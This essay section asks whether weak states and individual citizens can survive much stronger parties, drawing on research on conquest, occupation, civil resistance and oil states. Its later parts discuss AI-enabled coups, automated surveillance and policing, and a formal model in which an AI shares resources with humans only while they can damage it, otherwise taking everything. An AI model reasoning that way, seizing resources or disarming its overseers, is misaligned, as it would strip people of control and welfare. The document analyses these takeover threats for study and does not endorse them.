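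The cases of 2025 and 2026 follow the pattern only in part. Fazal writes in *Conquest Is Back* (2025) that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine was an outlier because it was an attempt to capture an entire sovereign country. The attempt failed, though Russia held about a fifth of Ukraine by 2025. The Ukrainian state survived and still made its own foreign policy, so it had much more independence than Hungary in 1956. People in the occupied regions had no self-rule, and millions of Ukrainians had left the country. Ukraine fought with a large army and a great deal of foreign weaponry, so its survival is poor evidence that a state can live beside a much stronger neighbour that it cannot hurt. Fazal worried in 2025 that more governments would be tempted to try conquest if Russia kept its gains, especially if other states recognised them.

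In a single night in January 2026, American forces struck targets in and around Caracas, seized President Nicolás Maduro and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. Dozens of people died in the raid. President Trump said that the United States would run Venezuela for the time being, but the vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, became acting president and most of the government stayed in office. Venezuela's borders did not change and it did not formally hand its foreign policy to Washington, so by Fazal's definition the state survived. But the raid showed how little self-rule a weak state may have when a much stronger one objects to its leader. Whether Venezuelans end up better or worse off is a separate question, as it was for Cambodians.

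### When governments kill their own people

For an argument about persons, the most informative cases are those in which a government killed its own citizens although the state was never in danger. Conquest also harms civilians: *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen 2012) lists forced migration and famine among the possible consequences, and Fazal adds that annexing armies often attack civilians indiscriminately to subdue or empty an area.

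Security from invasion may even make a government worse. Fazal draws on the political scientist Boaz Atzili, who argues that once borders were fixed, leaders of weak states no longer had to worry about defending them. Mobutu Sese Seko, the dictator of Zaire, could concentrate on enriching himself partly because the norm of fixed borders meant he did not need a strong army to keep his neighbours out. He therefore had one less reason to build a working state.

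In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust?* (2003), the political scientist Barbara Harff counted the most extreme cases of this danger, genocides and politicides. She defines these as sustained policies by governing elites or their agents, or by either side in a civil war, that aim to destroy a communal, political or politicised ethnic group in whole or in part. She found nearly fifty after the Second World War. They killed at least 12 million noncombatants and perhaps as many as 22 million, more than all the wars of the same period.

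In those same decades, states became safer from one another than they had ever been, so anyone looking only at the map would have concluded that the weak were more secure than before.

More recent figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, a Swedish research centre that publishes a count every year. Its category of one-sided violence covers the deliberate use of armed force against civilians, by a government or a formally organised group, that kills at least 25 people in a year. The series begins in 1989, and the Rwandan genocide of 1994 is by far the largest event in it. *Organized Violence 1989–2024, and the Challenges of Identifying Civilian Victims* (2025), by Shawn Davies and colleagues, reports at least 13,900 deaths in 2024. That total includes killings by rebel and jihadist groups as well as governments. It also undercounts governments' killings of their own people, because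 the definition excludes killings in government custody and deliberate starvation, which killed a large share of the victims in Cambodia.

Even Harff's higher figure is small relative to the number of people alive. Between 1945 and 2000, several billion people lived under governments that could have killed them, and far fewer than one in a hundred died in this way. This is better evidence for the hopeful reading than Luxembourg's survival, because it concerns people directly and the gap in power between a citizen and a modern government is wide. But almost all these governments needed their people's work, taxes and military service, so their citizens were not disempowered. Harff also found that nearly all the killing began during or soon after a civil war, a revolution or the collapse of a regime. That might reassure people too harmless for any ruler to fear, or it might mean only that rulers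 seldom had a motive to kill in quieter times.

### A narrower premise

Premise 2 is well supported if it means that recognised states, including very weak ones, have almost always continued to exist since 1945. It is less well supported for self-rule, which strong states have repeatedly taken from weak ones without moving a border, and it does not cover welfare. For the period before 1945, "mostly survive" overstates the survival rate even of states that European powers recognised, and it is false for states they did not recognise.

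One surviving weak state is still enough to show that survival does not require equal vulnerability, but the number of such states is less reassuring than people assume. Nobody has yet recognised an AI system as anything like a state, so someone reasoning about its chances should consider conquered states such as Benin and Badung as well as surviving ones such as Luxembourg. A citizen's position does not closely resemble either case, and the record of how governments have treated their own people is a better guide to a citizen's chances.

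## The cost of conquering and ruling a people

A strong state may leave a weak one alone because conquering it would take more resources than it is worth. The same consideration protects citizens only if their own government would also need to spend heavily to subdue them, and it has usually spent much of what it needs already.

A conqueror has to pay first to send an army and defeat whoever resists, and then to stay and make people obey. The two costs can differ greatly. American forces took Baghdad about three weeks after invading Iraq in 2003, then spent most of the next eight years fighting there. A country's distance and armed forces mainly raise the cost of taking it, while the size and nationalism of its population mainly raise the cost of holding it.

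### Getting there and winning

In *Conflict and Defense* (1962), the economist Kenneth Boulding described how military strength falls with distance from home and called the rate of decline the loss-of-strength gradient. Demarest, Welch and Bartles explain his diagram in *Risk Distance* (2016). It places two countries at different points on a line. A vertical line at each point shows that country's strength at home, and a line sloping down from its top shows how much strength remains further away. The two countries are equally strong where the sloping lines cross.

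Suppose country A has a strength of 100 at home, country B has 30, and A loses one unit for every 100 kilometres its forces travel. A arrives with 80 and wins if B is 2,000 kilometres away, but arrives with 20 and loses if B is 8,000 kilometres away. In general, A can defeat B on B's own ground only if its lead in strength is larger than what it loses on the way, so here B is safe beyond 7,000 kilometres.

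Boulding called a country unconditionally viable if nobody could conquer it, and conditionally viable if a stronger party could conquer it but refrained. Luxembourg and Bhutan are conditionally viable, because their neighbours have almost no distance to cross. Distance protects small countries far from any great power, but Boulding himself thought that missiles, aircraft and cheaper transport had made distance matter less. A strong state can also build bases near its target. Neither distance nor a mountain border keeps a citizen's own government away.

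An army can make a country hard to conquer even when the attacker is nearby. When the Soviet Union invaded Finland in November 1939, it had more than forty times as many people. It won after three and a half months, but it lost over 120,000 soldiers and settled for about a tenth of Finland's territory, leaving the country independent. Russia's losses in Ukraine have been higher still. In *Russia's Battlefield Woes in Ukraine* (2025), Seth Jones and Riley McCabe estimated that Russia had suffered around 950,000 casualties by the middle of 2025, including up to 250,000 dead, and had taken less than one percent of Ukraine's territory since the start of 2024.

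The smallest states cannot make invasion costly by fighting. Luxembourg has about a thousand soldiers. Germany overran it in a day in May 1940, and Iraq took about two days to overrun Kuwait in 1990. If cost keeps Luxembourg independent, it must be mostly the cost of ruling it after an invasion.

### How many soldiers it takes to hold a country

An occupier has to put soldiers and police wherever people live, to protect them from insurgents and to stop them from supplying the insurgents. The number it needs therefore depends mainly on the size of the population. In *Force Requirements in Stability Operations*, Quinlivan (1995) rejects the common idea that a government needs a fixed number of soldiers, often ten or twelve, for each guerrilla. He quotes Richard Clutterbuck, a British officer who had served in Malaya and called this idea "a dangerous illusion". Quinlivan counted soldiers and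 police together in several past operations. The last two columns of this table apply his ratios of forces to population to a country of ten million and to Luxembourg, which has about 680,000 inhabitants.

| Case | Security personnel per 1,000 people | For ten million people | For Luxembourg |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American zone of Germany, after October 1945 | 2.2 | 22,000 | 1,500 |
| Police in the United States, with civilian staff | 3.1 | 31,000 | 2,100 |
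| Indian Punjab, early 1990s | 5.7 | 57,000 | 3,900 |
| Dominican Republic, 1965 | 6.6 | 66,000 | 4,500 |
| Malaya, early 1950s, and Northern Ireland | 20 | 200,000 | 13,600 |

Britain used 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants in Malaya and Northern Ireland. Quinlivan did not propose this ratio as the minimum an occupier needs, though writers often credit him with that rule, and he calls his cases "suggestive rather than definitive". According to Downsizing Government's *Rightsizing U.S. Ground Forces*, the rule of thumb comes from a series of studies by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Many analysts used it to argue that the United States should have had two or three times as many troops in Iraq as the 150,000 it had there when Baghdad fell. Iraq had about 25 million people, so there were about 6 American troops per 1,000 inhabitants.

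At 20 soldiers and police per 1,000 residents, holding ten million people takes 200,000. Ordinary policing, at about 3 officers per 1,000, would take only 30,000.

The gap is wider in practice because soldiers in a foreign country have to go home, unlike police officers, who live in the towns they patrol. Quinlivan works out that if a fifth of an army is away at any time, on six-month tours, each soldier gets 24 months between tours. If a third is away, each gets 12 months, and he doubts that units could then train properly for anything else. Keeping 200,000 soldiers in place would therefore take an army of a million with a fifth away, or 600,000 with a third away. The active American army has about 450,000 soldiers. Quinlivan concludes that many countries are too big for outsiders to stabilise.

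Even at the highest ratio in the table, France would need fewer than 14,000 people, out of armed forces of about 200,000, to hold neighbouring Luxembourg. That would be inconvenient but quite possible. The force sizes Quinlivan calculates therefore make large countries much harder to occupy than small ones, yet it is the survival of small countries that needs explaining. If cost is what spares Luxembourg, most of it must come from other states' reactions and lost trade.

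The Dupuy Institute, which studies military history, reached a different conclusion about what determines the number of troops needed. It analysed 83 insurgencies, interventions and peacekeeping operations since the Second World War, and found that outcomes closely followed the ratio of government forces to insurgents. Above ten to one, the government nearly always won. This is a correlation, and governments may send more troops where they already expect to win. The disagreement still matters for citizens. If Quinlivan is right, the number of troops a ruler needs depends on how many people it rules. If the institute is right, it depends only on how many resist, and anything that helps the ruler find them makes ruling easier.

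### Nationalism

An occupier needs fewer troops if people accept its rule. Nationalism, the belief that one's own people should govern themselves, gives them a reason to reject it. It leads some people to join the resistance or hide its fighters, and to shame those who work for the occupier.

In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) examines 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars. He defines an occupation as temporary control of territory by a state that claims no permanent right to it. He counts one as a success if it secures the occupier's long-term interests at a cost that the result justifies. He finds seven successes, four mixed results and thirteen failures. Six of the successes date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, and the seventh is the allied occupation of France after Napoleon. In his 2008 book of the same title, he counts seven successes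 among 26 occupations.

His explanation is that an occupier needs years to build a stable order, but people resent it more the longer it stays. Three conditions give the occupier more time: the population feels it needs help to rebuild, both sides fear the same enemy, and the occupier makes a believable promise to leave. Japan in 1945 was in ruins and afraid of the Soviet Union, and it accepted American rule for almost seven years. Korea had suffered little damage in the war and wanted independence after decades of Japanese rule, so it resented the Americans who arrived that same year. Of the thirteen occupations in which people did not need help with rebuilding, eleven failed.

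Edelstein judges occupations by whether they succeeded for the occupier. He codes the United States occupation of Haiti from 1915 to 1934 as a failure, but Haitians still spent nineteen years without self-rule. Nationalism made Haiti harder to rule, and Washington eventually decided that the country was not worth the effort. Being hard to rule gives a people some protection against permanent conquest, but much less against a long occupation by a power that misjudges the difficulty or is willing to accept it.

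### Conquest that pays

In *Does Conquest Pay?*, the political scientist Peter Liberman (1996) found that ruthless invaders could repress opposition and compel a defeated society to work for them. He studied the German occupations of the two world wars, the Allied occupation of the Ruhr between the wars, Japan's empire, and the Soviet Union's economic relations with Eastern Europe. He disputes the common view that modern, nationalist, industrial societies are not worth conquering.

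Germany charged France 400 million francs a day for its own occupation, far more than the troops there cost. Liberman estimates that a resentful conquered country is worth about half as much economically as a committed ally of the same size. He also finds that Western Europeans contributed more to the German war economy than Poles, Ukrainians or Greeks did, partly because their economies were more productive. An occupier can easily extract wealth from an industrial society because its people depend on wages, railways and food from elsewhere, and by controlling these the occupier can make most people comply.

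Liberman limits the claim to ruthless occupiers, and says that those who refrain from repression meet mass opposition. This largely reconciles him with Edelstein, who excludes Nazi and Japanese wartime rule and Soviet control of Eastern Europe because the conquerors did not plan to leave. Edelstein's occupiers mostly wanted to install a friendly government and go home, while Liberman's wanted output, and some were willing to kill a great many people to get it.

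In *Vassals can be good for you* (Times Higher Education, 1996), a review of Liberman's book, Alex Danchev objects that the book's measure of "profitability" covers only what happens inside the conquered country. Liberman himself reports that outside powers made most conquests unprofitable. Germany's invasion of Belgium brought Britain into the First World War, and Japan's advance into Southeast Asia led to a war with the United States. This is reassuring for a small state, which does not need to be hard to hold if its conqueror would have to fight another power, but it is bad news for a citizen because it suggests that the conquered people's resistance was seldom what made conquest unprofitable.

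Repression has a worse record against insurgencies. In a study of 30 recent insurgencies, RAND researchers found that repressive tactics could win phases of a campaign but generally did not bring lasting success. They also found that foreign intervention could save a friendly government from defeat but did not raise its chance of a decisive victory, however many troops the foreigners sent. Many of these wars took place in poor countries with a large countryside where fighters could hide and feed themselves. A disempowered citizen of a rich country, who depends on a bank account and a supermarket, is more like a Belgian under German occupation in 1941.

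### Governing from inside

A foreign ruler needs local people to work for it. *To Dictate the Peace* (Marcum 2015) models local elites as agents who expect to suffer at home and abroad if they carry out the occupier's demands. The occupier has to reward them enough to outweigh this, or frighten them more than their neighbours do. If it succeeds, it can rule with very few of its own people. In 1942 Germany had fewer than 3,000 police in occupied France, besides its army garrisons, and relied on roughly 100,000 French policemen. Even in Malaya, about 71,000 of the 111,000 full-time security personnel belonged to the police, and most of these were local men.

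A government at home already has what a conqueror has to build. Its police speak the language and know the streets, and few of their neighbours see them as traitors. It has tax records, land registers and a court in every district. It does not have to rotate troops in and out, and the people it governs pay for its rule through their taxes. Most of them also obey most laws without being policed, out of habit or because they agree with the laws, so the police have to deal only with the cases where people don't.

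The number of security personnel needed to rule a people depends on how many of them accept the ruler and how much he asks of them, as well as on location. Northern Ireland was part of the United Kingdom, but Britain needed 20 security personnel per 1,000 people there because a large minority rejected its rule. India needed 5.7 per 1,000 in Punjab, also part of its own territory, even with a campaign that human rights groups accused of causing hundreds of disappearances and summary executions. The Americans held their zone of Germany as foreigners with 2.2 per 1,000, because the Germans were exhausted and the force had only to keep public order and suppress the black market. United Nations forces in Cambodia in the early 1990s had the same ratio and, according to Quinlivan, no presence outside the large towns.

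This gives citizens a weaker version of Luxembourg's protection. A government that turned on its ten million people might need to expand its police from 30,000 to something closer to 200,000. It would have to recruit the other 170,000 from the same population, which is hard if it means to harm most of them but much easier if it means to harm only a minority.

Nationalism can help a government rule its own citizens. The feeling that makes Luxembourgers resent a foreign garrison can also make citizens support their government against people it describes as foreign or disloyal, and some may volunteer to help persecute a minority. Other identities, based on region, religion or a memory of earlier self-rule, can lead people to resist the government instead. But these identities help a person only as a member of a group.

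### The problem a state has already solved

Luxembourg is small but organised. Before any threat arose, it already had a government that can make decisions, a police force that obeys it, a treasury, and diplomats who can call for help within the hour. By the transfer test, this organisation makes a people hard to rule, and a lone citizen lacks it. A mass movement could be a substitute, but citizens have to build it while the government is watching.

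Mass protest is hard to start because the risk to each person depends on how many others join. Suppose the police can arrest and process a thousand people a day. If 500 people gather in a square, all of them can expect arrest. If 100,000 gather, each runs a risk of one in a hundred. A large crowd would be fairly safe, but nobody wants to be among the first 500, and when people hide their opinions, nobody can tell how many others would follow. The economist Timur Kuran used this concealment to explain why the revolutions of 1989 surprised even many of those who took part.

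A government can keep a crowd small by finding its first 500 members early. East Germany tried to do this with its secret police, the Stasi, which in 1989 had about 91,000 employees and roughly 180,000 informers for 16.4 million people. Together that is between 16 and 17 per 1,000, nearly the ratio Britain used in Malaya. Even so, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig on 9 October 1989. They badly outnumbered the armed units in the city, and the local commanders let them pass.

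### Chenoweth on mass campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan tried to measure how often such movements succeed. They compiled a list of 323 campaigns of at least a thousand participants, between 1900 and 2006, that sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They classed each one as primarily violent or primarily nonviolent, and counted it as a success if it reached its stated goal within about a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the result.

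Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 percent of the time and violent ones 26 percent. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute most of the difference to the size of the campaigns. People who would never fight, including the old and parents of small children, can join a strike or a march, and the average nonviolent campaign was about four times as large as the average violent one. Chenoweth later observed that almost no government had survived a campaign that involved at least 3.5 percent of the population at its peak. In a country of ten million that is 350,000 people, more than the 200,000 personnel that an occupation at Malayan levels would have.

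These numbers have two weaknesses. The threshold of a thousand participants leaves out movements that the police broke up at the first meeting, much as the old lists of states left out the kingdoms that Europeans had conquered, so the rates cover only movements that had already solved part of the problem of organising. The line between violent and nonviolent is also blurred. In 2020 the political scientist Alexei Anisin recoded the campaigns to separate those whose members rioted or threw stones, and found that strictly peaceful campaigns had no clear advantage over those.

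Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth extended the count to 628 campaigns up to 2019. Fewer than 34 percent of the nonviolent campaigns since 2010 had succeeded, compared with fewer than one in ten violent ones. There were more movements than ever, but they were smaller. The average nonviolent campaign drew 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s and only 1.3 percent after 2010. Chenoweth blames a reliance on street marches over strikes, a tolerance of violent fringes, and organising through social media, which gathers crowds quickly but builds little lasting structure and lets the police read the plans. Governments had also learned from one another's mistakes. The decline began well before the AI systems of the mid-2020s, so those systems cannot have caused it.

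### Soldiers who refuse

Chenoweth and Stephan found that resistance campaigns were much more likely to succeed when soldiers or police changed sides or stopped obeying. Large and varied crowds make this more likely, because soldiers may have relatives in them. In February 1986, Ferdinand Marcos sent tanks against mutinous officers in two military camps in Manila. Hundreds of thousands of civilians blocked the road, the marines would not drive over them, and Marcos left the country within days.

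Hume had explained the general principle in his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*. He reasoned that rulers have only opinion to support them, because the governed always outnumber them. A sultan might drive his subjects like animals against their will, but he must at least have led his bodyguard "like men, by their opinion".

Soldiers who refuse orders are an unreliable protection, because a ruler needs only enough others who will obey. In May 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian, who commanded the 38th Army near Beijing, refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Tiananmen Square. A military court sent him to prison, and other officers carried out the order. In Bahrain in 2011, more than 6 percent of the population joined the protests, well above Chenoweth's 3.5 percent threshold, but the campaign failed. Bahrain had staffed much of its security force with foreigners,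 and Saudi and Emirati forces arrived to support it, so few of these men had relatives among the protesters.

### Machines that watch and machines that shoot

Bahrain's foreign policemen are the nearest precedent for an automated force, which would have no relatives among the people it policed. But automation raises some costs and lowers others.

Automation may make a country harder to conquer. In Ukraine, cheap drones have made it very dangerous for either army to move in the open, which has mostly helped whichever side is defending. A weak state that could never afford an air force can buy thousands of drones. But machines can also be used to attack. In July 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said it had captured a Russian position and its defenders using only drones and ground robots. If one side has far better machines, the defender's advantage may not last.

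The effect on the cost of holding a country is easier to see. A soldier who works 60 hours a week is on duty for little more than a third of the time, so a force of 200,000 has about 70,000 people at their posts at any moment. Doing the same job around the clock would take perhaps 100,000 machines, allowing for repairs. Because machines don't need home tours, they could replace the army of a million needed to keep 200,000 soldiers in the country, though they would also need technicians. This assumes robots that can search a house and calm a quarrel, which is much harder than watching a street. However, the Stasi used most of its people for watching.

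Governments already use machines to watch people. In March 2025 a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that Iran was enforcing the compulsory hijab with drones, facial recognition and a phone app through which approved users could report women in vehicles. A crowd of 100,000 was safe because the police could deal with only a thousand people that day. If cameras record everyone, the police can arrest the rest over the following months, or the government can freeze their bank accounts the same evening. The crowd can still overwhelm the police on the day, but people who expect to be punished later are less likely to come. If the cost of an insurgency depends on the number of resisters, as the Dupuy Institute holds, finding them early would save a ruler even more than replacing soldiers would.

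In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make an argument about coups similar to the one *Gradual Disempowerment* makes about states. A leader who commands loyal AI systems does not have to persuade officers and officials, who might refuse. Automated surveillance makes it harder for a crowd to form, and automated weapons make any crowd that does form less dangerous to the ruler.

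One proposed substitute is to make the machines refuse. The constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, published for its Claude models in January 2026 notes that power grabs have historically needed many people's help, and asks Claude to refuse to help with them, as a soldier or official might. This could work as long as the person giving orders cannot retrain the system or replace it with one that obeys. A government with its own models could do both. Soldiers can also each decide separately whether to refuse, whereas copies of one model would tend to decide the same way, so the protection could be very strong if the model refuses and worthless if it does not.

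### Whether better technology decides wars

Several writers on AI and strategy reply that such fears overrate technology. In most wars, a state spends only a fraction of its resources on a political aim, and the better-equipped side often loses these limited wars. The United States, whose economy was more than a thousand times larger than Afghanistan's, spent about $2.3 trillion on the war there, according to an estimate by Brown University's Costs of War project. It withdrew in 2021, and the Taliban took Kabul before the last American troops had left. The US government could have devoted far more to the war but did not think Afghanistan was worth it.

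The argument works well for weak states, and it fits Edelstein's findings. It transfers poorly to citizens, because a government fighting for its survival at home cannot withdraw, and its leaders may face prison or death if they lose. In Syria, Bashar al-Assad's government fought its own people for more than thirteen years, long after a foreign occupier would have decided that the country was not worth holding. Even abroad, the argument depends on expenses and casualties that automation could reduce. The Taliban did not have to defeat the American army, because they could wait for Americans to tire of spending money and losing soldiers. A strong party that loses only machines, and can replace them cheaply, has less reason to leave.

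A conqueror with automated forces would still have to decide what to do with a country after taking it. Machines can count people and stop them from gathering, but American forces in Afghanistan failed partly because they could not build a government that Afghans would defend. Automation may do little for a ruler who wants willing cooperation, but it would greatly reduce the effort of ruling for one who wants only to prevent unrest or take land.

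### Alone and in company

It takes a group to impose most of the costs that deter a conqueror. One person cannot force a ruler to station 20 policemen where there were 3, and if he alone refuses to go to work, the ruler does not need to send for troops.

A lone person who cannot defend himself is still protected by the difficulty of finding him and the conscience of whoever has to harm him. Both have saved many people. In 1943 Georg Duckwitz, a German official in Copenhagen, leaked the plan to arrest Denmark's Jews. Danes hid them and took them by boat to Sweden, and some 7,000 escaped. Conscience can protect a person who belongs to no movement, but only if somebody in the chain of command can have second thoughts. Automated surveillance and weapons threaten these two protections most directly, so a lone person may lose more from automation than an organised people would.

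Citizens are in a stronger position if they are already organised when the danger appears. Churches, trade unions and provinces with their own police fall somewhere between a lone person and a small state in their ability to resist. Solidarity, the Polish trade union, had nearly ten million members when the government imposed martial law in December 1981 and jailed its leaders. It lasted underground for more than seven years, printing newspapers on hidden presses and distributing them by courier. The state had tanks throughout, but not enough people to follow every courier. In 1989 Solidarity negotiated an election and won it.

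## Being needed by the strong party

A strong party that depends on a weak one has a reason to keep it alive and fairly content, even if it would easily win a fight. Dependence here means the share of the strong party's output that it would lose without the weak party's cooperation. Solidarity won legal status in 1980 after strikers occupied the Lenin Shipyard in Gdańsk and hundreds of other workplaces, and the Polish government could not run the economy without them. Dependence has also helped small states, but citizens have relied on it more, and they could lose this advantage if machines take over their work.

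### Ports, bases and banks

Some strong countries would lose something if a smaller one stopped cooperating. Ethiopia, a landlocked country of well over a hundred million people, moves about nine tenths of its foreign trade through Djibouti, a neighbour of roughly a million people that earns much of its income from the port. Djibouti also rents land for military bases to the United States, France, Japan and China. Luxembourg employs more than 100,000 people who live in France, and Bhutan sells India electricity from its rivers.

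Usefulness can also attract a conqueror. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 partly for its oil. In 2023 Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, alarmed his coastal neighbours by calling access to the Red Sea a matter of his country's existence. The danger depends largely on whether the strong party needs the people or only the place. A financial centre loses most of its value when its clients flee, so an invader of Luxembourg would destroy much of what makes the country useful. But a harbour or an oilfield keeps most of its value under a new owner. The United States wanted Diego Garcia for a military base and had no use for the islanders, so between the late 1960s and 1973 Britain removed the whole population of the Chagos Islands, at least 1,500 people.

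### Taxpayers, workers and soldiers

A government needs its citizens much more than France needs Luxembourg. *Gradual Disempowerment* draws on Charles Tilly's argument that rulers became more responsive to their subjects because they relied on them for taxes and military service. States had a reason to build schools when they wanted skilled workers, and to extend political rights when they wanted willing soldiers. Britain fits this account. In 1918, after conscripting millions of men, it gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, most women over 30, and men from the age of 19 who had served in the war.

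The paper distinguishes two ways people keep institutions working in their interest. One is deliberate, as when people vote, strike or boycott a company. The other is implicit, and arises because institutions that need human work have to support the people who do it. The paper suggests that the implicit kind may matter more, and that people underrate it because they have never seen what happens without it. Even regimes that committed atrocities could collapse if they failed to meet basic human needs.

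However, slavery shows how little being needed may help the weak party. Cotton planters in the American South depended almost entirely on the people they enslaved, which gave them a reason to keep those people alive and an equally strong reason to stop them from leaving. Being needed protects a weak party's existence fairly well, but it protects self-rule and welfare only if the weak party can withhold what the strong one needs.

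*Gradual Disempowerment* describes two outcomes if AI takes over most work. In the milder one, people grow richer through shares, benefits or a basic income, but gradually lose influence over the economy and the state. In the other, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until they struggle to afford necessities. According to the paper, redistribution would not restore people's influence, because a government that paid its citizens out of AI profits would gain leverage over them while their own leverage over the government disappeared.

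Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text by which companies meter the use of language models. The tax is meant to replace revenue that governments would lose as taxes on wages shrink, and they want it passed while governments still have a reason to pass it. It could pay for a lot of public services, but a government that got most of its revenue from the tax would need its citizens' work as little as an oil state does.

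*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios assume, openly or tacitly, that AI progress continues without interruption. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because they will have to deal with AI agents they cannot control and a growing number of redundant, disaffected citizens. People whom a government no longer needs may still be able to hurt it in a conflict, at least until it automates its police.

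### The evidence from oil states

The oil-funded rentier state is the closest existing case of a government that does not need taxpayers. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine expect AI to bring a similar "intelligence curse". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) explains their view that every industry could resemble an oilfield if companies can produce wealth by renting AI workers.

The political scientist Ross (2013) reviews the research on oil in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* and finds robust evidence that it helps authoritarian governments last. No country with high oil and gas income had successfully become democratic since 1960. Anar Ahmadov's meta-analysis of 246 estimates from 29 studies found that oil had a robust, nontrivial negative effect on democracy.

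The usual explanation is that oil money lets a government keep taxes low and buy off its rivals, and that people who pay little tax demand less in return. Ross describes a field experiment by Laura Paler in the Indonesian district of Blora that tested the claim about tax. Participants who received a "taxation" treatment monitored public officials more closely afterwards, while those who received a "windfall" treatment did not.

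The timing also fits. Ross reports that oil became a strong obstacle to democracy only in the late 1970s, after most oil-rich developing countries had nationalised their industries. Before that, foreign companies had taken much of the profit, so governments had less of it to spend.

If oil income makes rulers less responsive, losing it should make them more so. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (2022), Andersen, Hamang and Ross examined 36 countries whose production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of the 36 were more democratic, but this count overstates the effect because much of the world became more democratic in the same decades. Relative to the trend among oil producers, their democracy scores had risen by about 9 points on a 100-point scale after fifteen years. Government revenue fell, and protests for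 democracy became more common. The countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil. The researchers are cautious about claiming that falling production caused these changes, though they think it is the most likely explanation.

Critics dispute the finding that oil harms democracy. Michael Herb pointed out that oil also makes countries richer, which may help democracy enough to cancel the harm. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo compared countries with their own past, using data back to 1800, and found that the link disappeared or reversed. Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied that the link returns in the same data once the analysis allows the period after 1980 to differ from the period before. In *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, Brooks and Kurtz judge that scholars are perhaps further from agreement than a decade earlier. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll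 find that Guyana's recent oil boom has not transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts.

Benjamin Smith and David Waldner raise a more basic problem in *Survivorship Bias in Comparative Politics* (2020). They argue that oil helped decide which territories on the Arabian Peninsula became sovereign states. Without oil and the foreign protection it brought, some of the small emirates might now be provinces of a larger neighbour. They would then not appear in the data as separate autocracies with oil, so the correlation between oil and autocracy partly reflects which states survived. In their 2021 book, they conclude that researchers mistook particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a global curse. *Colonial origins of the resource curse* traces Brunei's sovereignty and its authoritarian government back to the years when Britain controlled the country and its oil.

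If Smith and Waldner are right, oil-rich states are weaker evidence that citizens suffer when rulers do not need them, but better evidence that weak states survive by being useful to stronger ones. Qatar and Brunei, for example, exist partly because a stronger state wanted their oil.

Even where the resource curse is real, it mainly affects self-rule. Qataris and Kuwaitis pay no income tax and receive free health care. In Equatorial Guinea, oil made the ruling family extremely rich while most people stayed poor. None of the three governments relies much on its people's labour for revenue, so dependence cannot explain this difference.

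### Mohseni's model

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, works out how much the strong party has to need the weak one. In his model, humans and AI systems divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x, between 0 and 1, and the AI gets the rest. They need not negotiate, as long as each can affect how well the other does.

The human payoff is 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the share of resources that humans hold and s is how productive those resources are in human hands. More resources always help, but each addition helps less than the one before. Before AI, humans held everything (x = 1) and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, about 0.63. AI raises s, which lets humans reach 0.63 with a smaller share. Mohseni calls this share x_h, and it equals 1/s. If AI makes resources five times as productive, x_h is 0.2.

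The AI's capability, κ, is its output per unit of resources. It produces at this rate only if humans receive at least a threshold share, x̄, which supports the workforce, institutions and infrastructure it relies on. Otherwise it produces at only a fraction θ of that rate. Mohseni calls θ the AI's independence. At θ = 0 the AI produces nothing without humans, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them, so 1 − θ is its dependence.

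If the two sides fail to agree, the AI takes all the resources and works alone, which gives it κθ. Humans may be able to damage it in the process, for instance by cutting its power. The AI's cost of conflict, γ, is the loss they could impose as a fraction of its full output. Humans lose a fraction δ of what they had before AI. The parameter α measures how much the AI cares about the human payoff, and is zero in the central case.

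Suppose the AI offers humans a share x that is at least x̄. It keeps κ(1 − x). Without an agreement it would get κ(θ − γ). It therefore gains from the agreement only if 1 − x is greater than θ − γ, which means that x must be less than 1 − θ + γ. Humans are better off than before AI only if x is greater than x_h. Both can be true only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ.

Capability cancels out because it multiplies both what the AI gets from cooperating and what it gets from acting alone. The right-hand side is the largest share the AI would give up, and it must exceed the share humans need. With x_h at 0.2, the condition works out as follows.

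| Independence θ | Cost of conflict γ | Upper limit on the human share, 1 − θ + γ | Does it exceed 0.2? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | No, it only equals it |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |

An AI whose full output is 100 would make 70 alone at θ = 0.7, so it gains by giving humans a quarter of the resources and keeping 75. At θ = 0.9 it would make 90 alone, so it would not give humans a fifth of the resources and keep 80. If humans can destroy 15 units of output, however, working alone yields only 75, and the AI does better by sharing. At θ = 1 humans contribute nothing, so the AI gains from the same split only if they can destroy more than a fifth of everything it could produce.

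In the cases where γ makes the difference, the AI would do better if humans did not exist. Mohseni therefore doesn't count these cases as mutualism, biologists' term for a relationship that benefits both partners. Humans would be safe only as long as the AI could not disarm them.

The condition assumes that γ is no greater than θ. It is necessary but may not be sufficient, because a share that suits both sides is sure to exist only if x̄ is also below 1 − θ + γ. At θ = 1 the threshold no longer matters, and the condition reduces to x_h < γ.

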